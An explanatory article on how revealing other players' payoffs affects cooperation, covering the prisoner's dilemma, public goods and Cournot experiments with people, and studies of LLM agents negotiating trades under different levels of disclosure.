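# Does showing other agents' payoffs to language-model players change cooperation in economic games?

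## Games, payoffs and what it means to show them

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player chooses an action and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Economists and psychologists have used simple games since the 1950s to study when people cooperate. Researchers now run the same games with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the players. In some of these experiments, they vary how much information each model gets about the other players' payoffs and compare how often the models cooperate, how often they reach agreement and how much they earn.

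An LLM agent is a language model that acts toward a goal, for instance by making offers, instead of only answering questions. Anyone who builds a system of several such agents has to decide what to tell each one about the others. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran Project Deal, an experiment in which Claude agents bargained on behalf of about seventy people for a week and closed 186 deals involving more than $4,000. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) starts from that experiment and this design problem. A buyer's agent may need to know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go as high as $1,000. If the seller's agent also knows the $1,000 limit, it can work out how far to raise the price before it loses the sale. Erdogan and colleagues use the term "information policy" for the choice of what to disclose, to whom and how precisely.

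### The prisoner's dilemma

A player's payoff is the number it receives for a given combination of everyone's actions. A payoff table, or payoff matrix, lists every player's payoff for every combination. The most familiar is the table for the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who can each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

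| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Here, defection is the best response to either choice, and the column player faces the same payoffs. Two players who each maximize their own payoff therefore both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

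Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no player gains by changing only its own action. Let *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) be player *i*'s payoff when it plays *a*ᵢ and the others play *a*₋ᵢ. The combination *a*\* is a Nash equilibrium if *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ\*, *a*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ\*) for every player *i* and every action *a*ᵢ available to it. If both players are defecting, one who switches alone to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone to defection gets 5 instead of 3.

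The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case of a social dilemma. In the usual definition, from *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), each individual earns more by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. One of Dawes's examples is driving during a pollution alert. A single car hardly changes the air, so each resident does better to drive, but all would breathe more easily if everyone cycled.

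### When a player's own numbers are enough

The argument for defecting compared 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, all of which are the row player's own payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that the argument "requires only that each player knows his own payoffs". Defecting is the row player's best response whether the column player faces the same temptation or earns most by cooperating. Standard theory therefore predicts that revealing the other side's payoffs changes nothing in a single round between players who pursue only their own payoffs.

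That prediction depends on what players care about. Dawes separates payoffs, the external rewards in the table, from utilities, which also cover altruism, norms and conscience. Dawes remarks that few of us would choose $500 for ourselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. A player who gives weight to someone else's payoff has to know what it is. Suppose the row player values each of the column player's points at a fraction *w* of one of its own. If the column player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to the row player and defecting is worth 5, so the row player prefers to cooperate when *w* exceeds two thirds. That threshold would change if the column player's payoffs were different. Players can also care about others' payoffs in a hostile way. Dawes cites competitive experiments in which people apparently tried to hold down the other person's payoff or widen the gap between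 their payoffs.

Repetition also matters because a player who will meet the same partner again can reward or punish earlier moves, and seeing the partner's payoffs helps the player forecast how the partner will respond. But if adding only the other player's payoffs changes cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, best-response reasoning about the listed payoffs cannot explain the change.

### When the other player's numbers matter

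In other games a player cannot find its best response without knowing something about the other side:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays Down | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

Up is the best response to Left (2 against 1) and Down is the best response to Right (3 against 0). A row player that sees only its own payoffs has to guess which the column player will choose. If it thinks the probability of Left is *p*, its expected payoff is 2*p* from Up and 3 − 2*p* from Down, so Up is better only if *p* is above three quarters. If it also sees the column player's payoffs, it can tell that Right gives the column player 2 and Left gives it 1, whatever the row player does. A column player that maximizes its own payoff will choose Right, so the row player should choose Down. For a row player that had been confident of Left, disclosure raises its own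 payoff from 0 to 3 and the total from 2 to 5. A row player that thought Left and Right equally likely would have chosen Down anyway.

By the same reasoning, disclosure can also reduce cooperation. In a variant that the Stanford entry calls a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, only one player has an unconditional reason to defect. Cutting the column player's temptation payoff from 5 to 2 in the first table produces such a game. The column player now does best by matching the row player's move, earning 3 instead of 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. The row player still does best by defecting, whatever the column player does. A column player that cannot see the row player's payoffs, and thinks the row player is more likely than not to cooperate, will cooperate and get 0. Once it sees those payoffs, it can predict the defection and will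 defect as well. Its own payoff rises from 0 to 1, but the players' combined payoff falls from 5 to 2.

In both of these examples, the player must read the other side's payoffs and also expect the other side to act on them.

### What experimenters actually disclose

A game has complete information when all payoffs are common knowledge, and incomplete information when some knowledge is private. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats information as an element of a game, alongside players, strategies and payoffs. Experiments on LLM agents vary this information in several ways, and "showing payoffs" can refer to quite different changes in the prompt.

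One way to show payoffs is to print the whole payoff table before play. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) have four agents (an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen) choose between two actions each, which makes 16 combinations. With visible payoffs, every agent reads all four players' payoffs for all 16 combinations before choosing. With hidden payoffs, it reads only a story, for example about a carbon tax that makes polluting unprofitable, and has to infer the incentives. The hidden condition withholds an agent's own payoffs as well as everyone else's. The table therefore gives an agent facts that even a purely self-interested player needs, so it could change the choices of agents that care only about their own payoffs.

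Erdogan and colleagues keep an agent's own values in view throughout and change how precisely it learns the other side's. They compare three levels:

- Least disclosure gives an agent only its own values.
- Coarse disclosure adds a summary of the other side's.
- Full disclosure adds the exact figures.

What the coarse summary contains depends on the setting. When two agents trade resources, it gives the other agent's ranking of the goods. When a buyer and a seller haggle over one item, it gives only whether the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and so whether any price could benefit both. In an auction, it gives the order of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost. A ranking would be enough for the Up-and-Down game above, since the row player needs to know only that the column player prefers Right, not how strongly. Exact values become useful when players are dividing a gain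 and one can push the other close to the worst deal it would accept.

Other experiments report earnings after each round. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors on a social network, and each agent's prompt contains the neighbors' actions and normalized payoffs from the previous round. The prompts call cooperation GREEN and defection BROWN to make it less likely that a model recognizes the game. Two GREEN players earn 7 each, a BROWN player earns 10 against a GREEN player who gets 0, and two BROWN players get 0. Since both actions earn 0 against a BROWN player, this is what the Stanford entry calls a weak prisoner's dilemma. An agent can use reported earnings to copy a neighbor who did well, without reasoning about incentives. These earnings cover only what has already happened, whereas a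 payoff table also covers combinations of actions that nobody has tried.

Finally, an experimenter can show players each other's actions but not their payoffs. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, run groups of ten identical agents for 20 rounds and add links that let one agent observe another's past actions, but never its payoffs. A player who had the payoff table and saw everyone's actions could calculate everyone's earnings, so showing the earnings would in principle add no information. But people react differently to seeing earnings than to seeing choices, which is reason enough to distinguish the two when studying LLMs.

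### Cooperation and Nash play

The outcome measures also differ. Cooperation means choosing the action that makes the group better off, whether or not it is best for the player alone. Nash attainment is the share of runs whose joint outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two measures conflict because the only Nash equilibrium is the outcome in which nobody cooperates. This seems to be why Flood and Dresher cared about the game, which they took as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games.

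In 41 of the 53 scenarios that Manoranjan and Gaikwad use, joint pro-environmental action is a Nash equilibrium, so agents that reach it are both cooperating and following their incentives. In the other 12, the equilibrium is the "tragedy of the commons", in which the industrialist pollutes, the government declines to regulate, the activist stays home and the citizen buys cheap goods. Agents can reach that equilibrium only by giving up cooperation. A rise in Nash attainment is therefore good for the group in the 41 scenarios and bad for it in the 12. Manoranjan and Gaikwad use Nash attainment to diagnose whether agents act on the incentives, and don't claim that equilibrium play is desirable.

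Nash attainment is also a strict measure because it scores the joint outcome, so a single stray action makes a run fail. If one prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the run fails even though the defector played a best response. The chance level also depends on the number of players. In a game with one equilibrium and two actions per player, random play reaches the equilibrium one time in four with two players and one time in 16 with four.

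In trade and auctions, no single action counts as cooperating. For these games, Erdogan and colleagues report realized gains, meaning the gains from completed trades as a percentage of the maximum available.

### Why more information can help one player and hurt a group

The statistician David Blackwell studied a lone decision-maker facing an unknown state of the world. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines an experiment as any observation whose probabilities depend on that state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second experiment is a noisy copy of the first, since a decision-maker with the first can always add the noise. The 1951 paper proved the converse only for two possible states. Sherman and Stein then proved the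 equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

Suppose, for example, that the column player in the Up-and-Down game chooses Left or Right with equal chance, whatever the row player knows. Without information, the row player does best with Down, which earns 2 on average. If it learns the column player's choice in advance, it earns 2 against Left and 3 against Right, or 2.5 on average. Learning the choice cannot push its best average payoff below 2, because it can ignore the information and play Down.

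The calculation holds the column player's behavior fixed. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) examines what happens when everyone hears the news and adjusts. It models a market in claims to future corn, with identical traders who will each have 200 units in a good state (probability 0.6) and 80 in a bad one. A single trader who secretly learns the coming state can sell, at the old prices, the claims that will turn out worthless, which raises that trader's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If all the traders learn it together, prices move at once, nobody can gain by trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

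Public news can harm traders whose circumstances differ. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks only in a wet year and a neighbor harvests 100 only in a dry year, with both kinds of year equally likely. If they agree to share before any forecast, each is sure of 50. If a perfect forecast arrives first, one farmer is known to have nothing to offer, so they make no deal. Before the forecast, each therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, which a risk-averse farmer likes less than a certain 50. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading was over. The conclusion is weaker if people can use the news to improve what they produce, for example by planting a different crop. It doesn't hold if they have already traded to their preferred positions when the news comes, which Hirshleifer thought was the more reasonable assumption.

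The information in Hirshleifer's work is about nature rather than other players' payoffs, so the work applies to LLM agents only by analogy. In both cases, disclosure changes what others do. Secrecy can also do harm. Erdogan and colleagues cite, alongside Hirshleifer, a 1983 result by Myerson and Satterthwaite that private information can prevent trades from which both sides would gain.

Blackwell's guarantee applies to an optimal decision-maker that can ignore useless information, which an LLM may not be able to do. Manoranjan and Gaikwad cite earlier work in which a game's framing affected LLM decisions more than its underlying structure did. Extra numbers in a prompt could therefore change a model's choice even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where they should make no difference, and could leave the model worse off even when no other player reacts.

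## Experiments with people who see each other's earnings

Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, pooled laboratory results on how earnings information affects people's cooperation in two kinds of social dilemma. In a public goods game, group members decide how much of their own money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. In an oligopoly game, a few firms in one market choose prices or quantities, and together they earn the most if they all keep prices high or quantities low. Competition authorities call this kind of cooperation collusion, and it raises prices for customers.

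In both kinds of experiment, the same people play for many rounds and receive some feedback after each one. Fiala and Suetens studied what happens when that feedback includes each other player's payoff from that round.

### The arithmetic of a public goods game

Take four players with 20 tokens each. Each player decides how many tokens to contribute and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whoever contributed. A player *i* who contributes *c*ᵢ therefore earns

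20 − *c*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄).

Each contributed token brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Contributing nothing is the best response whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium of a single round has no contributions at all. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the payoffs are:

| Free-riders | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
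|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 1 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 4 | – | 20 | 80 |

Suppose three players contribute all 20 of their tokens and a fourth contributes nothing. The pot of 60 grows to 96, and each player receives 24. The free-rider also keeps its own 20 tokens, so it ends up with 44. If one contributor sees these earnings and copies the free-rider, it raises its own payoff from 24 to 36 and cuts the payoff of the two remaining contributors to 16. If they also stop contributing, all four players end up with 20, less than the 24 that contributors earned when only one player was free-riding.

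The same thing happens with partial contributions. Everyone gets an equal share of the pot, so a player who contributes five tokens less than another earns five more. The top earner is always whoever contributed least, so copying the top earner can only lower contributions.

### What the meta-study found

Fiala and Suetens collected 71 studies of public goods games, with 5,565 participants, and 18 oligopoly studies, with 1,339. In every study, fixed groups of more than two people played for money over a finite number of rounds and could not communicate. For each version of an experiment, the researchers recorded what participants saw after a round: the group's total or average choice, each member's choice, each member's earnings, or their own earnings. Experimenters who show earnings often show choices too, so the researchers used regressions to estimate the effect of each kind of feedback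 with the others held constant.

The table gives the estimates for the two kinds that concern individual group members, controlling for features of the game such as group size. The public goods estimates are changes in the percentage of tokens that people contributed, which averaged about 40%. The oligopoly estimates are changes on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and 1 is the choice that maximizes the firms' joint profit.

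| | Showing each member's earnings | Showing each member's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, all games | −12 points | +6 points |
| Public goods, return per token below 0.7 | −18 points | +6 points |
| Oligopoly | −0.64 | +0.49 |

In both games, people cooperated less when they saw what the others earned and somewhat more when they saw what the others did. Across all the public goods games, the earnings effect shrinks to between 5 and 8 points and is no longer statistically significant without an adjustment for the return on a contributed token (0.4 in the example above). In games with a return below 0.7, which make up all but 12 of the treatments, the effect holds with or without controls. Only about one in nine public goods treatments showed individual earnings, so even this estimate rests on few experiments.

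A meta-study can also be biased if journals prefer to publish striking results. To check for this, Fiala and Suetens dropped the studies designed to vary feedback and reanalyzed the rest. The effect of showing earnings remained in both games, and was 11 points in public goods games. The effects of showing choices in oligopoly games were less stable.

In the first round of a public goods game, people who knew they would later see everyone's earnings contributed the same as people who knew they would not, so the effect seems to begin only once people have seen the figures. In oligopoly experiments, the first-round estimate is −0.48, not far from the overall effect, but it is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a large one.

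The ban on communication may also matter. Fiala and Suetens cite a market experiment by Gomez-Martinez and colleagues in which firms could talk to each other and make explicit agreements. In that experiment, information about payoffs led to more collusion.

### The same facts, shown as contributions or as earnings

Nikiforakis (2007), in *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, changed only the form of the feedback, which avoided most of the other differences that can affect comparisons across laboratories. At Royal Holloway, University of London, 48 students played the game described above in groups of four for ten rounds. After each round, players could punish a groupmate by paying one token to take away two of theirs. Six groups saw what each member had contributed, and six saw what each member had earned. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate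 one from the other, so both sets of groups had the same information.

Groups whose members saw each other's contributions kept contributing about half of their tokens throughout, but in groups whose members saw each other's earnings, contributions fell in every round after the second. First-round contributions were similar and, if anything, slightly higher in the groups that would see earnings. Nikiforakis compares two groups with similar first rounds and similar early punishment. By the last round, every member of the group that saw contributions gave all 20 tokens, while members of the group that saw earnings gave half a token on average.

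Players who saw earnings also punished less often, which explains part of the decline. The sample was small, with six groups per treatment, and the gap in contributions was significant only at the 10% level, and only from the sixth round on. But Nikiforakis (2010), in *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, also reported significantly less cooperation when people saw earnings, and suggested that the format of the feedback works as a coordination device. On that reading, groups that see a list of earnings converge on a different standard from groups that see a list of contributions.

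Bigoni and Suetens (2012), in *Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments*, also found that people contributed less with earnings feedback than with contribution feedback. People with a high propensity to contribute were more likely to copy the highest contributor and to seek information about individual contributions. Copying can therefore support cooperation when the most generous player stands out. An earlier version, *Ignorance is not always Bliss*, reported that contributions fell more slowly when participants received extra feedback on both contributions and earnings than when they received only aggregate information. This suggests that earnings information need not reduce cooperation when participants also see the contributions behind the earnings.

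### Firms that copy the most profitable rival

Copying has a more extreme effect in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997) used four identical firms, a price of 100 minus total output, and a cost of 1 per unit. The firms' joint profit is highest when they produce 49.5 units in total. Total output is 79.2 units in the Nash equilibrium (19.8 per firm) and 99 units in the competitive outcome (24.75 per firm), where the price equals the cost per unit and no firm makes a profit.

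Suppose all four firms start at the Nash equilibrium, where each earns 392, and one raises its output to 24.75. The price drops from 20.8 to 15.85. The firm that expanded now earns 368, but the other three earn only 294. A rival that imitates the most profitable firm will therefore copy the expansion, even though it lowered that firm's profit. If all three rivals copy it, total output reaches 99 and profits fall to zero. Huck, Normann and Oechssler draw on a proof by Fernando Vega-Redondo that firms which imitate the most profitable rival, and occasionally experiment at random, end up at the competitive outcome almost all the time in the long run.

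In the experiment, 120 people played for 40 rounds in groups of four. Some groups knew the demand and cost conditions and learned their rivals' total output after each round. Over the last 35 rounds, these groups produced 84 units on average, fairly close to the Nash equilibrium. Groups that had the same information and also saw each rival's output and profit produced 91.

Groups that knew nothing about demand or costs produced 102 units if they saw only their own profit and 147 if they also saw each rival's output and profit. Players in the 147-unit groups lost money in almost every round, and Huck, Normann and Oechssler suspected that these players had not understood the situation. When the experimenters added a short description of the market, output over the last 20 rounds averaged 96 units, close to the competitive level of 99.

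Of the 24 people who had both the market information and their rivals' results, 16 moved at least partly toward their best response, and only 6 moved significantly toward the output of the most profitable firm. This minority of imitators seems to have been enough to raise total output. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) ran a separate Cournot experiment to look for imitation of success and found players "rather reluctant to imitate".

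The design also revealed rivals' outputs and profits together, so it cannot isolate the effect of showing profits. Nikiforakis reports that in a 2002 experiment by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, people who saw individual profits behaved more competitively than people who saw only individual outputs.

### Imitation, self-interest or rivalry

In the public goods game, copying the top earner and learning one's own interest both lead to zero contributions, so a decline doesn't show which one caused it. In the Cournot market, total output settles at 79.2 units if each firm learns its best response, but rises to 99 if firms copy the most profitable rival. The extra output in groups that saw rivals' results is therefore hard to explain as firms learning their own interest, but it could come from rivalry rather than copying. The firm that expanded from 19.8 to 24.75 units lost 24 points of profit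 but reduced each rival's by 98, which would suit someone who mainly wants to earn more than the others.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) make the case for self-interested learning in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. They tested a common explanation for falling contributions, conditional cooperation, in which people are willing to contribute if others do and give less once others disappoint them. In Lausanne, 616 people played the 20-token game for nine rounds, again in groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6. After each round, some saw only their own earnings, some only their groupmates' contributions, some both and some neither, but nobody saw a groupmate's earnings.

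Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among people who saw only contributions. Adding a player's own earnings to the contribution feedback also sped up the decline, even though a player who understood the game could have calculated those earnings. Many players did not understand the game. Before the main game, participants played one round with computers that contributed at random and could not benefit from contributions, and 82% still contributed something. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether the contribution that maximizes a player's own earnings in a single round depends on what the others contribute, only 25% correctly answered no. On this evidence, much apparent early cooperation is confusion, and people stop contributing as they learn that it loses them money. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains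 the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached the same conclusion from data on 237 published games.

Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, had already objected to an earlier version of this argument. He argued that evidence from many treatments, cultures and brain studies shows that people are prosocial, not mistaken.

Even if the confusion account is right, it does not fully explain why seeing other people's earnings matters. Participants in Nikiforakis's experiment saw their own earnings in both treatments, yet only the groups that saw each other's earnings stopped cooperating. In the meta-study, feedback about a player's own earnings had no detectable effect, but most treatments included it, so there was little to compare. The confusion account could fit these results if confused contributors learn what free-riding pays faster by seeing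 a groupmate earn 44 tokens than by seeing themselves earn 24. Imitating the groupmate would then be a quick way for them to find the choice that serves their own interest.

Nikiforakis preferred the explanation that people who see each other's earnings compare them and start to compete. In the public goods game, a person who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens and each groupmate gains 0.4, so the giver's earnings fall by a full token relative to each groupmate's. This gives a person who cares about rank an even stronger reason to keep the token. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked people about their motives, 54% chose making as much money as possible, 28% avoiding unequal outcomes and 6% making more than others. But those people had never seen their groupmates' earnings, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would have reacted to them. Fiala and Suetens concluded that their data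 could not distinguish among three explanations: imitation, a sharper focus on money and a reaction to inequality.

Imitation may also be temporary. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017), pairs of players chose an effort level between 0.1 and 6 in each of 600 eight-second rounds. Their combined earnings were highest when both chose the lowest effort, and the Nash equilibrium was 3. Players didn't know the payoff formula, but after each round they saw both players' efforts and earnings. In half of the pairs, each player also saw a curve showing what their own earnings would have been at every other effort level.

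In the first 25 rounds, players without the curve tended to copy a partner who had put in more effort and earned more, and average effort was 3.65. They later switched to matching their partner's moves in both directions and reversing course when their own earnings fell. Over the last 300 rounds their effort averaged 1.23, well on the cooperative side of the equilibrium. Players with the curve kept moving toward their best response and averaged 2.62. Median earnings in those rounds were €6.01 with the curve and €9.56 without it.

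Each player could see the other's earnings throughout, and the pairs without the curve still learned to cooperate. In this experiment, giving players information about their own untried options hindered cooperation. A payoff table in a language model's prompt includes that kind of information as well as the other players' payoffs.

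## Trade and auctions when agents know each other's exact values

In Erdogan and colleagues' market experiments, agents can always work out what a deal is worth to themselves, and they learn from disclosure only what it is worth to the other side.

The researchers tested ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 from xAI. In the main runs, copies of one model played every role, and each model faced the same markets under least, coarse and full disclosure. The researchers told every agent to maximize its own gain, as an agent bargaining for a client might. Besides trade and auctions, they studied bargaining over a single price, where disclosure affects whether agents agree and how they split a fixed gain.

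### Finding gains and capturing them

Two traders have to find a deal that benefits both and settle who gets how much. Erdogan and colleagues call these tasks value discovery and value capture. Knowing the other side's values can help with both. Trying to capture more value can reduce the total gain if an agent prefers a smaller deal on better terms or demands so much that the deal fails.

To separate the two, the researchers score each negotiation in three ways. In trade and auctions, all three scores are percentages of the largest total gain the market allows:

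- Candidate quality, *Q*, is the score of the best offer anyone made, whether or not the other side accepted it. In trade, an offer counts only if it leaves both agents at least as well off as no deal.
- Realized performance, *W*, is the score of the final outcome, or what earlier sections called realized gains.
- The realization gap, *L* = *Q* − *W*, is the part of the best offer that the agents failed to turn into an outcome.

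Realized gains are *W* = (*S* of the outcome − *S* of no trade) / (*S* of the best possible outcome − *S* of no trade), where *S* is the agents' total gain. A change in realized gains is Δ*W* = Δ*Q* − Δ*L*, where *Q* is candidate quality and *L* is the gap between candidate quality and realized gains. If disclosure raises candidate quality by 5 points and widens the gap by 12, realized gains fall by 7.

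Any failure to complete a good offer widens the gap, even a simple misjudgment, so a wide gap doesn't prove that agents bargained greedily. *Q* is also based on the best offer in a conversation, so agents that haggle more have more chances at a high score.

### An exchange of two resources

In the trading game, agent A starts with two to six units of one resource and one unit of another. Agent B starts with the reverse. Both can see the inventories, and each prefers the resource that the other has more of. Each agent's per-unit values for the two resources add up to 100, and its preference can range from mild (45 and 55) to strong (5 and 95). Six combinations of preference strengths, five inventory sizes and three ways of assigning the preferences to A and B make 90 markets.

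The agents alternate for up to eight messages, starting with A, and each can make at most three proposals. A counteroffer replaces the current offer. If nobody accepts an offer, both agents keep what they had.

An agent's gain is the value it places on the units it receives minus the value it places on the units it gives. Take a market in which A has three units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and three of Y. A's preference is mild: it values X at 45 and Y at 55. B's is strong: it values X at 95 and Y at 5. Three possible deals are:

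| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X | 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 | 100% |
| 2 X | 3 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 | 83% |
| 1 X | 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 | 67% |

Suppose B offers to swap three Y for three X. A gains 3 × 55 − 3 × 45 = 30, and B gains 3 × 95 − 3 × 5 = 270. A then counters by offering only one X for the three Y. A's gain rises from 30 to 120, B's falls from 270 to 80, and the total falls by a third. B is still better off accepting than walking away. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other agent's gain and the total, compared with the offer it replaces.

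The total falls because A keeps two units of X that are each worth 50 more to B. In this market, every unit that moves to the agent who values it more adds the same 50 points, since each agent's two values sum to 100. The one-for-three deal moves four of the six units that should move, so it realizes 67% of the maximum.

In the two-resource markets, A needs only B's ranking of the resources to find the deal with the highest total. If A knows that B prefers X to Y, it can infer that B gains from any equal swap and that a larger equal swap is better for both of them. The largest equal swap has the highest total of any deal. But A cannot infer from the ranking whether B would give up three Y for one X. With the exact values, A can see that B would accept, since B would be trading 15 points for 95. A careful reasoner would therefore need the exact values only for capture.

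Before running any model, the researchers sorted the markets by which agent could add more to its own gain through such a trade. In the example, A could add more because B wants the exchange much more than A does. If B tried the same thing by offering two Y for three X, A would lose 25 and refuse. A could add more in 30 markets, B could add more in another 30, and the two are equal in the rest.

### Which models gained and which lost

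Replacing rankings with exact values moved realized gains in opposite directions:

| Model | Coarse disclosure (rankings) | Full disclosure (exact values) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, and Grok 4.3 did better. Gemini 3.7 Flash did better only in the markets where A and B had equal opportunities to extract. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) reported from more than 80,000 games among 13 earlier models that the effects of market rules, such as what each player knows, depend on which models are playing.

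GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 captured almost all the available gains from rankings alone, so finding better deals could add at most three points. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 missed about 30% of the gains with the same rankings. They seem to have needed exact values to find deals that the rankings already implied. Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 made better proposals and reached better outcomes under full disclosure.

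Where total gains fell, agents also made more extractive counteroffers. In markets where B had the greater opportunity, the average number per negotiation rose from 0.63 to 1.50 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Luna also made more in all three groups of markets, but its total gains still rose. An extractive counteroffer lowers the total only if the other agent accepts it or if it prevents a better deal. A model that used to miss good deals can gain more from better proposals than it loses to harder bargaining.

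With GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, full disclosure helped the agent with the greater opportunity but hurt the other agent more. For example, when B had the greater opportunity and both agents were GPT-6 Sol, disclosure raised B's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and cut A's by 22.5%. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both agents gained in every group of markets.

In one conversation that the researchers chose as an illustration, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents did worse with exact values than with rankings. Under least disclosure they swapped one unit each, for 50% of the maximum. When they knew the rankings they swapped two each, for 100%. When they knew the exact values, agent A got two units of Y for one of X, which realized 75%. Across all 90 markets, however, the model did better on average with exact values than with rankings.

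The trading prompt may account for part of the extraction. It includes the sentence "Equal quantities, full exchange, equal gains, and immediate agreement are not objectives." It also instructs agents to calculate the other side's gain from each serious option when they have exact values, and to prefer a better counteroffer if the other side would probably accept it. Every disclosure condition used these instructions, but only agents under full disclosure had the exact values needed to calculate the other side's gain. Agents without these instructions might use the other side's values less.

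The researchers also ran every model at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning might help the weaker models find the best deal from a ranking, or help all of them extract surplus. The confidence intervals reflect differences between markets and don't account for how much a model's behavior would vary if it played the same market again.

### Agents that know the other side's priorities and do not profit

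Knowing what a partner wants doesn't guarantee that an agent will get a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, model, color and warranty. Some agents got a ranked summary of which terms mattered most to the other side. Comparing agents with and without the summary resembles comparing coarse disclosure with the least disclosure, whereas the trade results above compare coarse with full disclosure.

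The researchers scored each agent from 0, where it might as well walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. With 100 trials per condition, the averages were:

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

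When only the seller had the information, the buyer benefited. The seller's loss is uncertain, at less than twice its margin of statistical error, but there is no sign that the seller gained. In their written reasoning, informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Sellers then tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

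Cosentino and colleagues also had agents write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, this did not make the deals more efficient, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

In this experiment, information helped the agents slightly with discovery and hardly at all with capture. The main runs used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, and a replication used DeepSeek-R1. The summary gave agents no figures for calculating how far to push. The agents in the two-resource markets were mostly newer models. They had exact values, a simpler deal to optimize and a prompt that explained the calculation step by step. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-6 Sol's informed agents extracted more and the car sellers did not.

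### When exact values raise the total

A ranking is not enough when there are many resources. Erdogan and colleagues extended six of their markets from two resources to six and then ten, and also tested each with the resource names swapped. With ten resources, it is better for an agent to keep some of the units it holds in abundance, so swapping every abundant resource realizes only 43% to 72% of the maximum.

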